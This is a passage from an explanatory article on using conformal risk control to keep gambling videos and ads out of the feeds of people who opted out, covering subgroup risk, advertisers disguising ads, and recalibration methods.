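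Removing videos and replacing them both made the recommendations worse. As the limit got stricter, removing videos sharply reduced nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that rewards putting the most relevant items near the top. Replacing them reduced it less. Recall fell with both approaches because the filter also removed new videos that people would have liked. At a limit of zero, the method had to remove or replace the entire set.

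These results don't show how people would feel about the repeats. The researchers assumed that a repeated video was as relevant as its first watch time suggested. Normally only 2.6% of the videos these users watched were repeats, so a feed with many more of them could soon become dull.

Old videos are an even worse choice for someone who has just stopped gambling. The person may have watched hundreds of betting videos to the end without flagging any, and the method would treat all of them as safe. A platform should also apply the exclusion to the replacements, or use only videos the person has watched since opting out. De Toni and colleagues also suggest using videos people have liked or saved for later, but a former bettor's saved videos would need the same check.

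### What an average can hide

The limit applies to the average across users. Suppose 95% of people flag 0.5% of what they see and the other 5% flag 10.5%. The average is exactly 1%, but people in the smaller group flag about two videos in every set of 20. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, shows that a group that makes up 5% of cases can have up to 20 times the average risk. A 1% limit could therefore allow a risk of 20% for that group.

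People who have opted out of gambling could easily be such a group. The platform can calibrate a separate threshold for them, which needs far less data than calibrating one for each person. Even 999 such people would be enough for a 1% limit on the group's average.

A separate threshold would also be fairer to everyone else. In the Kuaishou test, people who frequently flagged items had the most influence on the shared threshold, which removed more than necessary for people who rarely flagged anything.

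Newer research tries to make conformal methods less cautious. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) limits a different risk, the harm that a change to recommendations does to the users it makes worse off. The method allowed more changes and improved recommendations on average, but this harm rose from 1.11% to 1.25% under a limit of 2%. That tradeoff is sensible for a shopping site testing a new ranking, but a person who has opted out of gambling gains nothing when a platform lets harm rise closer to the limit. The platform should therefore treat the limit as a maximum and aim for less harm than it allows.

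### When advertisers change the data

The proof assumes that the next set resembles the calibration sets. Advertisers who reword or relabel their ads make this false on purpose.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ads are for betting. After calibration, the filter removes 91 of them and nothing else, which leaves 9 betting ads among 909, or 1%. The advertisers then disguise 30 of the 91 as sports news. Now 39 of the 939 remaining ads are for betting, or 4.2%. Because the calibration data contains no disguised ads, the threshold stays the same and the platform's records will still show that it met its 1% limit.

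*Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives a formula for the possible damage:

New risk ≤ limit + distance between the old data and the new

The distance, called total variation, runs from 0 for identical data to 1 for data with nothing in common. If a change affects one set in ten, the distance is at most 0.1, and a 1% limit becomes 11%. But if every set of 20 gains one ad of a kind that never appeared before, no new set matches an old one and the distance is 1. The limit then rises above 100%, although the extra ad would add at most 5 percentage points to the risk. The formula is therefore of little use to a platform when a new disguise spreads to everyone.

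### Methods for changing data

Gradual change is the easiest to handle. A platform can give more weight to the calibration sets that most resemble current ones. The weighting method in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) kept risk within its limit in simulations with drifting data and sudden changes. Weighting works when known kinds of content become more or less common, but it can't help with a disguise absent from the calibration data, because there are no examples of it to weight more heavily.

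Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that guards against adversaries. The platform lists the changes an advertiser could make, tries each one on every calibration item, and uses the worst result for each item to choose the threshold. The guarantee then covers only the listed changes.

One approach, based on Hardt and colleagues' model of disguise, is to list every change an advertiser could realistically make. In the earlier example, the platform would calibrate as if every betting ad scored 0.4 lower than it does. Like a lower threshold, this would also remove many harmless ads. Using features that are hard to fake would shorten the list and make the filter less strict.

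Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with data that change in response to the threshold itself. Their method starts with the safest threshold and relaxes it in steps, collecting new data after each one. It takes a step only if:

measured risk + sampling margin + τ × size of the step ≤ limit

The sampling margin allows for chance, and τ allows for how strongly people might react. Suppose the limit is 1%, the measured risk is 0.4% and the margin is 0.2%, which leaves 0.4 percentage points. If τ is 2 percentage points per unit, the platform can relax the threshold by 0.2 units, because 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The risk stays within the limit at every step with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

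Starting with a strict threshold suits an opt-out because it protects the user from the first day. But the platform has to guess τ from what it knows about advertisers. The method also assumes that the data depend only on the threshold and that small changes to the threshold cause small reactions. An advertiser who discovers a new disguise while the threshold stays the same breaks the first assumption. The researchers tested the method on predicting loan defaults, where applicants may change their behaviour to get credit but have fewer ways to disguise themselves than advertisers have to disguise an ad.

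A guarantee that covers every possible change isn't practical. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction, which risk control builds on, can in theory be extended to any data, but they call the most general version "exceedingly impractical to compute". *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) recommends monitoring for changes and then recalibrating or accepting a larger risk.

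For opt-outs, recalibration depends on flags, and pooling flags across users makes it much faster. If a disguised betting ad reaches 100,000 people who have opted out and 1% flag it, the platform has 1,000 flags, perhaps within a day. It can then hide the ad from everyone else who opted out and recalibrate with the new data. One person's flags would take weeks to show the same problem. The platform would need to check for false flags, since a company could pay people to flag a competitor's ads.

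Flags from ordinary use can only make a filter stricter, because people can't flag what they never see. To find out whether a looser threshold would be safe, the platform could ask reviewers who have no gambling problem to judge a random sample of the hidden ads, so that former bettors wouldn't have to see them.
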